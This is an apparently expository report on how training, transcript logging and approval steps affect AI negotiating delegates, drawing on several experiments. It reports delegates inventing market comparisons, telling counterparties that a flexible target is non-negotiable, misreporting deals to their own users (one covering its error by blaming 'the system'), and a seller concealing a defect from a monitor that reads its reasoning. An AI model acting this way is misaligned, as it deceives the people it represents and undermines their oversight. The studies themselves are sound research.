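The buyer quickly learned to open very low. Between the 12th and 20th rounds of training, it opened so low that the seller kept walking away, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. The score stalled because a few very cheap purchases only just made up for the failed negotiations, which scored zero. The buyer then raised its opening offers, and deals recovered. It later lowered them again, but by then it had learned to keep the seller talking, and the deal rate held at about 90%. On products it hadn't seen in training, the finished buyer closed 92% of possible deals and captured 84%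 of the surplus on them. GPT-5.4 closed the same share of deals but captured 44% of the surplus.

Hua and colleagues also rewarded results alone and got more mixed effects on impasse. In a game about dividing books, hats and balls, training on results reduced the share of negotiations that ended without a deal to 0.5%, from 4.5% when the model had learned only by imitation. In a meeting-scheduling task adapted from SocialReasoning-Bench, a Microsoft test of whether agents serve their users, the trained model scheduled 74% of meetings, against 92% for a comparison model. The meetings it scheduled were better, and the share of games that ended in the principal's favourite slot rose from 16% to 38%.

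The scoring rule helps to explain the missing meetings. A missed meeting and a meeting in the principal's worst slot both scored zero, so training gave the model no reason to prefer that slot to no meeting. That rule is wrong for a principal who needs the meeting, since whoever sets the score for "no deal" also determines how readily the delegate will walk away.

In both experiments, the training covered every negotiation, including the failures, and the researchers knew both sides' limits. A firm that trained its delegate on managers' approvals would know much less, because managers review only the deals that reach them. They would never see that the delegate had failed to buy a bicycle it should have bought for 85. Liu and colleagues' buyer scored zero when a negotiation failed, which discouraged it from opening too low. A delegate trained only on finished deals would have no such check.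 This is an inference, since neither experiment used approvals as its score. It is also an inference that a delegate with a memory would drift toward low openings after reading that its principal had rejected the last three prices.

Training can also teach a delegate to make things up. When Hua and colleagues trained their buyer by imitation, before any training on results, the share of its messages citing market comparisons rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The game supplied no such information, so the buyer invented some of these comparisons. A manager who sees only a good price would still approve the deal.

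### Toughening by the principal

Review could also make negotiations tougher even if the delegate has no sign that it is being reviewed. A principal who reads a log full of quick concessions can lower the price ceiling, rewrite the instructions or switch to another model.

No experiment in this literature has followed principals through repeated rounds of reading and adjusting, so this is also an inference. Two findings make it plausible. Walsh reports that many of the MIT entrants assumed a ruthless agent would do best, and a principal dismayed by a soft transcript may well think the same. Switching models also affects outcomes. When Liang and Xu paired leading models from different companies, swapping which one bought and which one sold changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points.

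An example shows where repeated tightening could lead. Suppose a cycling club wants ten bicycles, each worth 100 to it. The lowest prices the ten sellers will accept are 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95, and the price in every deal is halfway between the seller's minimum and the ceiling in the delegate's mandate.

| Ceiling in the mandate | Deals reached | Average price paid | Club's total gain | Total gain, club and sellers |
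|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 86.25 | 137.5 | 275 |
| 80 | 7 | 72.50 | 192.5 | 245 |
| 60 | 3 | 57.50 | 127.5 | 135 |

Cutting the ceiling from 100 to 80 helps the club, because it loses three bicycles on which it would have gained little and pays much less for the rest. Cutting it again to 60 leaves the club worse off than it was at 100. But the average price on approved deals falls with each cut, so a committee that looked only at those deals would think both cuts had worked.

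### When firmness starts to cost

If a delegate concedes too easily, making it somewhat tougher corrects the problem. Toughening starts to harm the principal when the lost deals would have been worth more than the better terms gained on the remaining ones. It reduces the two sides' combined gains as soon as it loses any deal inside the bargaining zone.

Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer against GPT-5.4 as the seller, a tougher opponent than the one it had trained with. The trained buyer closed 75% of possible deals, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4 in the same role. It needed to gain about 22% more than GPT-5.4 on each closed deal to make up for the lost ones, and it gained more than two and a half times as much.

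On average, the trained buyer took about 41% of each negotiation's surplus, left the seller about 34%, and lost about 25% to impasse. GPT-5.4 as buyer took about 18%, left the seller 73%, and lost only 9%. The trained buyer's principal has good reason to be pleased, even though its agent lost nearly three times as much of the surplus as GPT-5.4 did.

A principal can account for its own losses from impasses by dividing the delegate's total gain by the number of negotiations it entered, including those that ended without a deal. The principal doesn't need to know which impasses were needless. This average leaves out the other side's losses, which matter to a buyer who needs the same suppliers next year.

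The advantage also depends on the delegate's opponent. Liu and colleagues' buyer scored 0.77 against a seller like the one it had trained with, 0.41 against GPT-5.4 and 0.12 against a seller whose prompt told it to refuse nearly everything. They trained only buyers, so their experiment can't show what happens when both sides use trained delegates.

In the bicycle example, suppose the club keeps its profitable ceiling of 80, and each seller, after reading their own delegate's transcripts, tells it to hold out for 10 more than they would accept. Only five deals now go through. The club gains 125 and the sellers 75, both less than the 137.5 each side gained before either tightened its instructions.

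## Keeping a log and reading the transcript

Storing a delegate's messages, reading them and acting on them are separate steps. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) sets out a sequence that Schillemans described for accountability in general. The accountable party first gives information about its conduct, then answers questions about it, and finally receives a judgment, which may bring a penalty. A log provides only the information, and only if someone reads it.

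Suppose a cycling club's AI agent exchanges 40 messages with the seller of a bicycle, and the club's server stores them all. The messages will change how the club bargains for its next bicycle only if a committee member reads them and then, unhappy with an early offer of 80, lowers the price ceiling or rewrites the agent's instructions.

Human negotiators who know that their principal will read a record of the talks can feel pressure that affects even their first offer. A principal can log an AI agent's work without creating that pressure, as long as the prompt gives no sign of the log. If the prompt mentions a reader, the pressure may return, and its effect probably depends on who the reader is.

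### What each reader makes unsafe to say

The principal already knows their own reservation value, so a delegate gives nothing away by revealing it to them, but does risk their disapproval. "I might go to 85 if you could add the spare wheels" may be a sensible way to test the other side, but a principal who wanted firmness will see it as a concession.

The counterparty has every message the delegate sent it, but not the private part of the log, which may include the mandate, the delegate's notes and the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In Liu's experiment, one sentence stating the principal's limit cost the principal the whole surplus, and a leaked log could do the same. A leak can also hurt later negotiations, since a supplier who sees last year's ceiling can guess this year's.

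Admissions in the log could hurt the principal before a court or regulator. For example, a shop's delegate might try to settle a refund dispute by writing that the parcel may have left the warehouse late, and that sentence could help the customer prove the claim in court. US federal courts generally don't let parties use settlement offers to prove a disputed claim, partly to let people make such offers freely. But this protection has exceptions, and a regulator may want the same log for another purpose.

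The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) oversees relations between American employers and unions. According to Burr & Forman's *NLRB GC Declares Secret Recordings in Bargaining a Per Se NLRA Violation*, the Board held in *Bartlett-Collins* that insisting on a court reporter at contract talks could "stifle negotiations in their inception". Other Board decisions, from 1977 to 1985, also stopped parties from insisting on reporters or recording devices.

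The Board's acting general counsel, William Cowen, went further, arguing in a memo announced in June 2025 that secretly recording the talks is a violation in itself (NLRB, 2025). This is a legal argument rather than a ruling, and it applies to union bargaining, not to a firm's purchasing software. Two AI delegates that negotiate by text couldn't follow such a rule, because negotiating by text produces a transcript.

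### Why a record discourages tentative offers

Posturing, which is bargaining to impress an audience rather than to get the best result, does the most damage to integrative agreements, because the two sides first have to find a trade that benefits both.

Suppose the buyer trades early payment for the spare wheels. The wheels are worth 20 to the buyer and 5 to the seller. Paying today instead of next month costs the buyer 2 and is worth 15 to the seller. The trade adds 28 to the surplus of 40, but neither side knows this until one of them asks something like "If I could pay today, would you include the wheels?"

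The question reveals that the buyer has cash and wants the wheels. A shrewd seller may use both facts to hold out for a higher price. A negotiator who expects no audience can take that risk, since some of these questions lead to better deals. But a transcript preserves each question that failed, and a reader who knows how the talks ended can easily call it a mistake because it gave away information and got nothing in return. A statement like "Seventy is our price" looks firm in the transcript whether or not the seller accepts it.

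Without such questions, the pair may still agree on 80 for the bicycle alone and miss the extra 28. A principal who tracks only how many deals the delegate closes would see nothing wrong.

People who don't want to speak on the record can talk outside the formal meeting, such as in a corridor. In European Union talks, the use of informal breaks has varied with how open the formal meetings are. An AI delegate usually can't speak off the record, because the same system logs everything it writes.

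Cranefield and Oren note that people become more risk-averse when they expect to account for their actions. They think a rational software agent designed to reason about accountability should avoid this, but a system with human biases built into it might not. A language model trained on human writing could well have such biases.

Pan and colleagues counted how often AI delegates presented a user's flexible preference to the counterparty as a fixed requirement, a behavior close to posturing. This happened in 2.9% of negotiations when the agent had only written instructions and in 17.4% when it could consult a simulated user. One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent against inventing a stricter limit, but the agent then told the counterparty that the target was non-negotiable. Such claims were almost unrelated to how much the agents earned.

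The simulated users never saw what the agents wrote to each other, so expecting someone to read the transcript can't explain the increase. The hedges in the user's conversation with the agent may have been lost when the agent wrote to the counterparty. Whatever the cause, a principal who read the transcript would catch the misstatement.

### Open and closed doors

Economists have modelled what changes when principals can watch their representatives bargain. The principal sees only the result in closed-door bargaining, but also sees the offers in open-door bargaining.

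*Career Concerns of Bargainers* (Fingleton and Raith, 2005) models a buyer and a seller who each hire an agent. Some agents are skilled at finding out the other side's limit, but principals can't tell which ones. All the agents want to look skilled, so the unskilled ones choose at random between aggressive and soft bids, while the skilled ones use what they discover.

In this model, agents bargain more aggressively and less efficiently when their principals can watch. An earlier version of the paper, Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, calls this posturing and links it to a higher chance of delay or disagreement. Principals may therefore prefer not to watch.

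The result assumes that the principal is unsure of the agent's skill and doesn't know the counterparty's limit, as is usually true of someone using an AI delegate. It also assumes that the agent cares about its reputation. An AI delegate has no career, but the company that sells it has a reputation to protect. If that company knows its customers judge the agent by its transcripts, without knowing what the other side would have accepted, it has a reason to make the agent look tough. It could do this through the prompt or the training. If this inference from the theoretical model is right, a principal can't prevent the toughness just by not telling the agent that someone will read its messages.

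Being watched can also make a representative tougher without any posturing. In *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, Perry and Samuelson (1994) studied constituents who must approve the final agreement whether the talks are open or closed. In open talks, the constituents can also end the negotiation after the other side rejects an offer.

The club's delegate can open with a lower offer when the committee is watching, because refusing is riskier for the seller. Suppose the delegate offers 70 to a seller who would accept 60, and the seller expects that refusing would bring an offer of 80. Accepting gains the seller 10, and refusing gains 20 if the talks continue. If the committee is watching and has a 60% chance of ending the talks after a refusal, refusing is worth only 8 on average, so the seller accepts 70.

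Perry and Samuelson also found an opposing effect. Constituents learn from a rejection, presumably that the other side needs better terms, and this makes rejecting more attractive. In their model, the fear of losing the deal outweighs this effect.

Representatives gain strength from their constituents' power to end the talks, provided the counterparty knows about it. A committee has this power if it follows the messages live and can stop the delegate, but not if it reads the transcript a week later. Live review has a drawback, since the committee will sometimes end talks that would have produced a good deal.

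Openness has benefits as well as these costs. Stasavage (2004) wrote *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* in response to calls for international organisations to bargain in public. Stasavage accepted that openness can help people hold officials to account, but argued that scholars had paid too little attention to its possible harms. The paper's model gives four hypotheses about when open or closed bargaining works better and who will favour each. Stasavage found support for them in eighteenth-century disputes over publicity in national parliaments and in the more recent dispute over opening the deliberations of the EU's Council of Ministers.

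How closely constituents watch their representative should depend partly on the risk that the representative will serve someone else. Where that risk exists, watching may be worth a few lost deals. Principals have good reason to watch AI delegates, since nearly half the agreements in Liu's tests of openly downloadable models breached a duty to the principal.

Openness also doesn't always make people more competitive. In Agranov and Tergiman's experiment, *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, participants used private messages to compete for favours from whoever held power. When all communication was public, they competed less and divided the gains more equally. However, their audience was the other bargainers, not a principal. Being watched was also among the weaker influences in Druckman's meta-analysis, so the pressure in these models may be small on average, even among people.

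### Models told that someone is watching

The experiments on AI systems show that telling a model about an observer can change what it writes, but they provide much less evidence on whether it changes the offers the model makes.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) reports 100 sessions in which four agents running on GPT-5.2 debated whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. Each session lasted ten rounds and used one of five descriptions of who was watching, with 20 sessions for each description. To roughly measure how varied the agents' vocabulary was, the researchers divided the number of different words by the total number of words, then compared the first round with the last.

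| What the prompt told the agents | Rise in vocabulary variety | Average message length, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers monitor and evaluate the session | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| Unnamed observers monitor and evaluate it | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system monitors and evaluates it, with no humans present | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody monitors it | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are the audience but do not monitor it | 17.7% | 1,239 |

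Only the gap between the highest and lowest vocabulary figures is statistically significant. The more useful comparison is between monitoring by researchers and no monitoring, and that gap of 4.3 percentage points could be due to chance. The result for message length is clearer, since agents with an audience that did not monitor them wrote significantly longer messages than all the others, though only by about 3%.

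The researchers also report that, for four of the prompts, the averages of repeated runs agree to within half a percentage point. This close match is puzzling rather than reassuring, because sessions varied so much that separate runs would normally differ by a point or two.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo read the debates and found that monitored agents favoured numbered points and bold headings, while unmonitored ones wrote flowing first-person prose. Both groups made much the same arguments. If this pattern carries over to negotiation, an agent that expects its transcript to be read may produce one that looks more orderly without getting a better bargain.

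The study's setting was very different from negotiation. It tested one model on one topic, the model's own nature, and that topic may make a model unusually sensitive to an observer. The agents made no offers or concessions. Every prompt also mentioned monitoring, even if only to deny it. To decide whether to tell an agent about a log, a firm would also need results from a prompt that doesn't mention monitoring.

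In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) told a bargaining agent that someone might read its messages. The agent was selling a used car for $12,600 and had instructions to hide a failing transmission that could cost about $6,000 to replace. A small monitoring model read the seller's private reasoning and messages, and warned the buyer's agent when the seller seemed to be concealing something.

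The researchers ran each version 100 times. About 8% of negotiations ended without a deal when there was no monitor, and 41% did when the monitor ran without the seller's knowledge. The rate rose to 56% when the prompt also told the seller that a third-party monitor might review its reasoning and messages.

The increase from 41% to 56% is the informative one, because the monitor warned the buyer in both versions and only the notice to the seller changed. The researchers ran no significance tests, but a standard test on their counts finds this difference just significant at the usual threshold. The notice didn't make the seller more honest, as the monitor flagged 103 messages without it and 109 with it.

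So telling a bargaining model about a monitor probably did lead to fewer deals, but the experiment doesn't show that the seller became tougher. Some sellers that knew about the monitor gave up and admitted the lie, which could easily drive a buyer away. Many of the monitored deals that closed were well above a fair price for the car, so walking away was often the right choice for the buyer. The monitor also worked for the other side, whereas a principal reading its own delegate's transcript wouldn't warn the counterparty.

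Other models may react differently. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed how strongly models recognised that they were being tested, and found that the effect on compliance with harmful requests varied in size and direction between models. A firm that tests its own agent with and without a mention that someone will read the transcript should count conditional offers and questions about the counterparty's priorities as well as deals, since posturing would reduce these offers and questions first.

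### Choosing what to read

What the principal chooses to read affects what they learn. It may also affect whether the delegate makes tentative offers, but only if the delegate knows about the log. No experiment described here compares the options, so the comparison below is mostly inferred from the evidence above.

Reading every transcript in full catches the most problems, including cases where the agent disclosed its principal's limit but still got an acceptable price. However, it also means the reviewer judges every probing question the agent asked, and a firm with thousands of negotiations can't do it by hand.

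Reading a random sample of transcripts takes less work than reading them all and still catches common faults. Suppose a firm runs 2,000 negotiations and reads 60 of them. The chance of finding at least one example of a fault is about 95% if the fault occurs in 5% of negotiations, and about 45% if it occurs in 1%. The sample should include failed negotiations, because if an agent never explores trades, some of the evidence will be there.

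A human representative might relax on learning that the committee reads only 3% of transcripts, whereas a model could react to the mention of a reader whatever the percentage. Sampling saves reading time, but if the firm tells the agent about it, the agent may still hold back tentative offers.

A firm can also open the log only after a dispute. This leaves the delegate free to explore in ordinary negotiations, and the likely reader, a lawyer or a court, will care more about false statements and admissions than about soft bargaining. But a counterparty that learned the delegate's limit and got an excellent price has no reason to complain, so a principal worried about weak bargaining would review the wrong cases.

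Reading the transcript only after the talks have ended also keeps the principal from stepping in too early. A principal who sees "I might go to 85" as it happens may step in before the seller has answered and forbid a question that would have uncovered a good trade. The principal will still judge the question with hindsight, so it helps to read the transcript up to the question before looking at the result.

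Summaries keep tentative offers from being scrutinized by leaving out the wording, but their value depends on who writes them. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents misreported the negotiation to their own users in about 13% of games. The rate was 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming that the seller wouldn't go lower, though the seller had never written that. Misreporting was unrelated to how well the agents did, so a good result doesn't show that the summary is honest.

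A separate program could write the summary from the full log, listing the offers, any disclosure of the principal's limit and the reason the talks ended. It would make mistakes too, so the principal would need to compare a few summaries with their transcripts. Coffey and colleagues checked 60 of their monitor's warnings by hand and found 50 correct, but they did not measure how many deceptions it missed.

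For most principals, it is probably best to keep the full log, not mention it in the delegate's prompt, and read a random sample after the talks end, with automatic checks for disclosed limits and breaches of the mandate. A firm that must keep records by law or contract can usually still decide who on its own side reads them and when. It may have less control over what the counterparty learns. If the firm has to announce that it records the conversation, the other side's AI delegate will receive that announcement and may become more guarded, even if the firm's own delegate does not.

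## Approving or rejecting the finished deal

A firm can keep a log without telling its AI delegate, but it can hardly hide an approval step, because a delegate that can't commit the firm to a deal needs instructions to bring the terms back first. Requiring approval can also make a delegate bargain harder, even if it has nothing at stake and no habit of pleasing people. If a buyer refuses every price above 60, its delegate can't close the deal at 70, even if the buyer would have been better off paying 70 than getting no deal.

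### A second limit

The approval line is the worst price at which the principal will sign the deal. In theory it should equal the reservation value, because refusing a finished deal usually means having no deal. But a buyer who would gain from a deal at 75 may still refuse to pay more than 60, either as a tactic or because 75 is more than the buyer had hoped to pay.

Governments negotiate under a similar arrangement, because a treaty usually needs support at home. Putnam (1988) compared this to playing at two tables at once, one with foreign negotiators and one with domestic legislators, ministries and interest groups. The agreement must then pass a yes-or-no vote at home, since any change would reopen the talks. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the agreements that would pass.

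A small win-set helps a negotiator win concessions, because a diplomat who can truthfully say "I could never get it accepted at home" has a reason for refusing that the other side can't argue away. The economist Thomas Schelling had made the same point decades earlier, tracing a negotiator's power to a "manifest inability to make concessions". Putnam recounts that in the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators.

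But a small win-set also makes the talks more likely to fail, because an agreement has to lie in both sides' win-sets. Suppose a bicycle is worth 100 to a club and 60 to its seller. If the club's committee will approve no more than 80, the possible prices shrink from 60–100 to 60–80, which favours the club. If the committee lowers its limit to 55, no price is acceptable to both sides. Putnam's real example is the Falkland Islands dispute, in which London or Buenos Aires rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons before the two countries went to war.

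A strict approver can also damage the negotiator's credibility. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a negotiator makes a promise in good faith and the people at home refuse to honour it. If a buyer keeps rejecting deals its delegate has agreed to, the supplier has good reason to stop offering the delegate its best price, or to insist on dealing with someone who can sign.

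Putnam argues that the less the people voting on a deal would lose if the negotiation failed, the fewer deals they will approve. This should worry a firm whose purchasing managers must approve its AI agents' deals. A manager who rejects a high price avoids having to justify it, while the resulting shortage may be another department's problem.

However, binding instructions can be a stricter form of control than approval. Suppose a club committee of 20 sends a delegate to buy a bicycle. Nine members want a road bicycle or nothing, nine want a cargo bicycle or nothing, and two prefer the cargo bicycle but would take either. If they vote on instructions beforehand, the cargo bicycle wins by 11 to 9, and the delegate must turn down a cheap road bicycle. If the delegate instead brings back an offer for the road bicycle, 11 members will vote to buy it, because the alternative is now no bicycle.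 The example is adapted from Putnam, who concluded that binding instructions can rule out agreements that the voters would have ratified.

### When both sides draw a line

Suppose a shop wants a used display cabinet that is worth 80 to it. The shop doesn't know the lowest price the seller would accept, which is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100. Each side sends a delegate with a price limit. If the limits allow a deal, the price is halfway between them.

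If both delegates hold their principals' true limits, they agree whenever the cost is below 80, which is 80% of the time. In those deals the cost averages 40 and the price 60, so each side gains 20 on average. Failed negotiations yield nothing, so each side's expected gain is 0.8 × 20 = 16.

Now the shop's manager tells the delegate that only a price of 60 or less will get a signature, so the delegate bargains as if the cabinet were worth 60. The delegate and the seller agree only when the seller's cost is below 60. In those cases the cost averages 30 and the price averages 45. The shop gains 80 − 45 = 35 on an average deal. The probability of a deal is 0.6, so the shop's expected gain is 0.6 × 35 = 21. The seller gains 15 on an average deal, and its expected gain is 0.6 × 15 = 9.

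The seller can do the same. If the seller approves only prices at least 20 above cost, and the shop still approves only prices up to 60, the delegates agree only when the cost is below 40. The cost then averages 20, the seller's minimum price averages 40, and the agreed price averages 50. Each side gains an average of 30 per deal, but deals happen only 40% of the time, so each side's expected gain is 12.

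| What the delegates hold out for | Chance of a deal | Shop's expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True limits on both sides | 80% | 16 | 16 |
| Shop at most 60, seller at cost | 60% | 21 | 9 |
| Shop at most 80, seller at cost plus 20 | 60% | 9 | 21 |
| Shop at most 60, seller at cost plus 20 | 40% | 12 | 12 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do worse when both are selfish than when neither is. The shop's line raises its expected gain from 16 to 21 against a seller who adds nothing, and from 9 to 12 against one who adds 20. The seller gains from its mark-up in the same way. When both hold out, each gets 12 instead of 16, and half of the deals that would have benefited both sides are lost.

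Neither side has a reason to back down alone. If the mark-up is 20, the shop can't do better than a line of 60, and if the line is 60, the seller can't do better than a flat mark-up of 20. So the two stop tightening and get stuck at the point where half of the deals fail.

The shop's line helps it only because the delegate knows about it. Suppose the manager keeps the line secret and rejects any finished deal above 60. The delegates still bargain with the true limits, so the price exceeds 60 whenever the cost exceeds 40. If a rejection is final, the shop closes 40% of its negotiations and its expected gain is 12, compared with 16 if it signed every worthwhile deal. A principal may have good reason not to mention a log, but keeping an approval line secret loses deals without getting a better price.

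A line can also be too strict even when the other side adds nothing. The shop does best with a line of about 53, and it would do worse with any line below about 27 than with no line at all.

This example depends heavily on the halfway rule, which real negotiations won't follow exactly. The rule may be a reasonable approximation for AI delegates, since all nine of Liang and Xu's models leaned towards even splits. The shop's ignorance of the seller's cost matters more, because a manager who knew that the cost was 70 would raise the line and buy the cabinet. Chlass and Miettinen, who ran an experiment on negotiators binding themselves in advance, cite theoretical work showing that when both sides know the cost of backing down, commitment typically changes only how they split the gains. So most of the damage comes from fixing a line before anyone knows what the other side needs. If a delegate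 reports the best offer it had to refuse, along with any deals it closed, its principal has a chance to correct this.

Putnam notes that prisoner's dilemmas are less severe between parties who expect to meet again, because each can respond to the other's selfishness next time. A shop and its regular supplier might therefore both return to their true limits, but neither can see the other's approval line. When the shop's delegate refuses 65, the supplier can't tell whether the cabinet is worth less than that to the shop or the manager is holding out, so it doesn't know how to respond.

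A strict line does protect a principal from a delegate that discloses its limit. A delegate told only 60 can't reveal the shop's real limit of 80, so any deal it closes leaves the shop at least 20 ahead.

### What the consent step did to AI delegates

The cabinet example assumes that a delegate adopts the approval line as its own limit. It doesn't show that asking for consent makes AI delegates bargain harder, and the best available experiment suggests that consent alone has very little effect.

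Pan and colleagues reran their games with four of their eight models to separate the effect of the simulated user's advice from that of its approval. They removed the consent step, so that an agent's acceptance ended the negotiation. Agents with a user earned 24.0% more than agents without one when the step was included, and 22.5% more when it was removed.

Most of the gain came from what the user told the agent. When the user gave real guidance before the talks and only stock replies afterwards, the gain was 18.6%. When the user gave only stock replies throughout, such as "I'll leave it to you", there was almost no gain. In one transcript, the user's first instruction is to "open with a strong but negotiable proposal", which is advice to bargain harder. The user's advice therefore seems to have made these agents tougher more than the user's power to approve the deal did.

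That result doesn't rule out that requiring approval causes needless impasses. In these games, a refusal only sent the agent back to negotiate, whereas a refused supplier may leave. The comparison also covers earnings and misconduct, but not how many negotiations failed or how much the counterparties lost. And the simulated users did not try to enforce a limit well short of their reservation values, the case in which the cabinet example predicts trouble.

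The consent step had a much clearer effect on honesty. Agents misled or pressured their own users in 13.4% of negotiations with the step and 4.3% without it. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because agents describe the deal when they ask for consent, which gives them an occasion to misdescribe it. Letting users read the messages between the two agents didn't help, as the rate in that version was 13.9%.

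A user can approve a deal that their agent has misreported. In one experiment, two agents were dividing books, hats and a ball. The counterparty offered the user both hats, but the user's agent reported an offer of both hats and the ball, and the user approved. The agent's private reasoning shows that it then noticed the mistake, but it told the user that "the system" was asking for confirmation of a different allocation. The user avoided the bad deal only because the experiment's software attached the true terms to the confirmation request.

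The user then refused the true terms. The hats alone were worth 6 points to the user, the promised bundle was worth 7, and no deal was worth nothing. Refusing was a reasonable risk with plenty of time left. But the agent's false report had raised the minimum the user would approve from just above 0 points to 7, and a principal who had learned to expect the ball might have kept refusing the hats until time ran out.

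An approval request should therefore contain the terms copied by software from the actual offer, with the delegate's own account kept separate.

### How well principals judge a finished deal

Someone who approves a deal can compare it with having no deal, but seldom with the deals a better negotiator would have reached. Anthropic's Project Deal provides unusually direct evidence of how much people notice the difference.

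In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Each chatted with Claude for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then posted listings and haggled with one another on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting their principals or needing anyone's approval. In the market whose results counted, more than 500 items were listed and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

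Three other versions of the market ran alongside the real one, for research only. In two of the four, each participant was equally likely to get Claude Haiku 4.5, then the company's smallest model, or the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

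Afterwards, participants saw their results from all four versions without knowing which model had represented them or which market was real. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 ranked the Haiku results higher, a split that chance would often produce.

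A sample of 28 people is too small to rule out a modest preference for the better agent, and a couple of dollars on a colleague's old belongings is easy to overlook. A professional buyer with a price history would be better at spotting such differences. Still, the differences were large relative to the prices, and participants could see all four sets of results, whereas a real principal sees only one. Someone offered $38 for a broken bicycle would probably have approved the deal if they had no other price to compare it to.

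Project Deal provides little evidence that principals disappointed with their agents would do better by asking for tougher ones. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell each item, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their items that sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more, which was also not a significant difference. Participants chose their own instructions, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of models, which Anthropic assigned at random.

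Approval would have helped with another kind of mistake. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one they already owned. The principal would have caught this immediately, but the agent didn't know what they owned. Checking finished deals works best for facts like this, which the principal knows for certain. It works much less well for prices, because the principal doesn't know what the other side would have accepted.

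The problem is worse when a deal covers several issues. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports 160 negotiations between AI agents, 96.2% of which ended in agreement. The conversations read like competent bargaining, but only 0.7% of the agreements were efficient, in the sense that neither side could have gained without the other losing. The average deal wasted 20.5% of the value available to the pair. Picking at random from the packages both sides would have accepted would have wasted only 3.7 percentage points more on average. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, yet 76.6% of the deals got it wrong. A principal who checked such a deal against their reservation value would correctly approve it, and never learn that a better one was available at no loss to the other side.

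### Judging by what one expected

When approvers can't see what deals were possible, the obvious yardstick is what they expected. The University of Texas thesis *Biased judgment and decision making in constituents evaluating representatives in negotiation* tested this with a version of the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Constituents tended to choose representatives whose offers matched their own expectations. They also rated those representatives more highly and were more willing to rehire them, whatever the outcome. Offers above their expectations put them off as much as offers below. Constituents did not learn to overcome this bias over time.

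Willard's (2016) doctoral dissertation, *Judgment and decision-making bias in representative negotiation selection and evaluation*, reported that constituents judged highly optimistic representatives more favourably than realistic ones, even when the optimists failed to deliver. This bias appeared even when constituents had not chosen the representative themselves, and also when the negotiation was about losses instead of gains. In negotiations with several rounds, constituents kept rejecting offers.

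The two sets of findings seem to conflict, since an optimist who promises more than people expect should put them off as much as a pessimist does. They are compatible if constituents are already optimistic, because the optimist then matches their expectations, but neither work settles whether this is so. Willard also looked at whether people's sense of risk and control causes the bias and found mixed or weak evidence, so the pattern is more reliable than any explanation of it.

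If the pattern holds for AI delegates, which nobody in this literature has tested, the delegate's first message has a surprisingly large effect on which deals the principal approves. Suppose two delegates each bring back a deal to buy a cabinet for 70. The first had said it would aim for 50, and the second had said 70 was likely. The first delegate's principal may well think more highly of its delegate than the second's does, but be more inclined to reject the deal. A company that sells negotiating agents would then profit from making them sound confident, while its customers would refuse deals they might otherwise have approved.

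A price depends on how badly the other side needed to sell as well as on the delegate's skill, so even a perfectly calibrated approver who looks only at results will reward some lucky delegates and punish some skilful ones.

Willard found that giving constituents information about the possible outcomes helped. This suggests that an approval request could state, next to the terms, what similar goods have recently sold for and what the principal would lose without a deal. That would bring the decision closer to the vote in Putnam's account, which is between this agreement and none. Congresswoman Lynn Martin described such a choice when she explained her support for a flawed tax bill in 1986, saying, "The choice today is not between this bill and a perfect bill".

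### Approving every move

A cautious principal may want to approve each offer as well as the final deal. Customers of the purchasing start-up Lio begin this way. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested what is lost when a human stays in charge of each move, and how much people want to stay in charge.

In their experiment, 243 people played three bargaining games each, in groups of three. Players held coloured chips whose value differed from player to player. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Players kept any gain as a bonus. In each game, the whole group could use one form of help, always from the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and any player could ignore it on any turn.

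- The adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or discard.
- The coach waited for the player to draft a move and then commented on it.
- The delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but could not stop it.

For another game, 44% of players said they would choose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% no AI. Many who preferred the adviser liked staying in control.

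Neither the adviser nor the coach brought a measurable gain, but the delegate seems to have helped. Human-only groups in an earlier experiment, reported in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), captured 53.7% of the largest possible joint gain. Groups with access to a delegate captured about 8 percentage points more. That difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for Zhu and colleagues' three comparisons (p = 0.10), and the gain for individual players was weaker still. People probably earned most with the delegate, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

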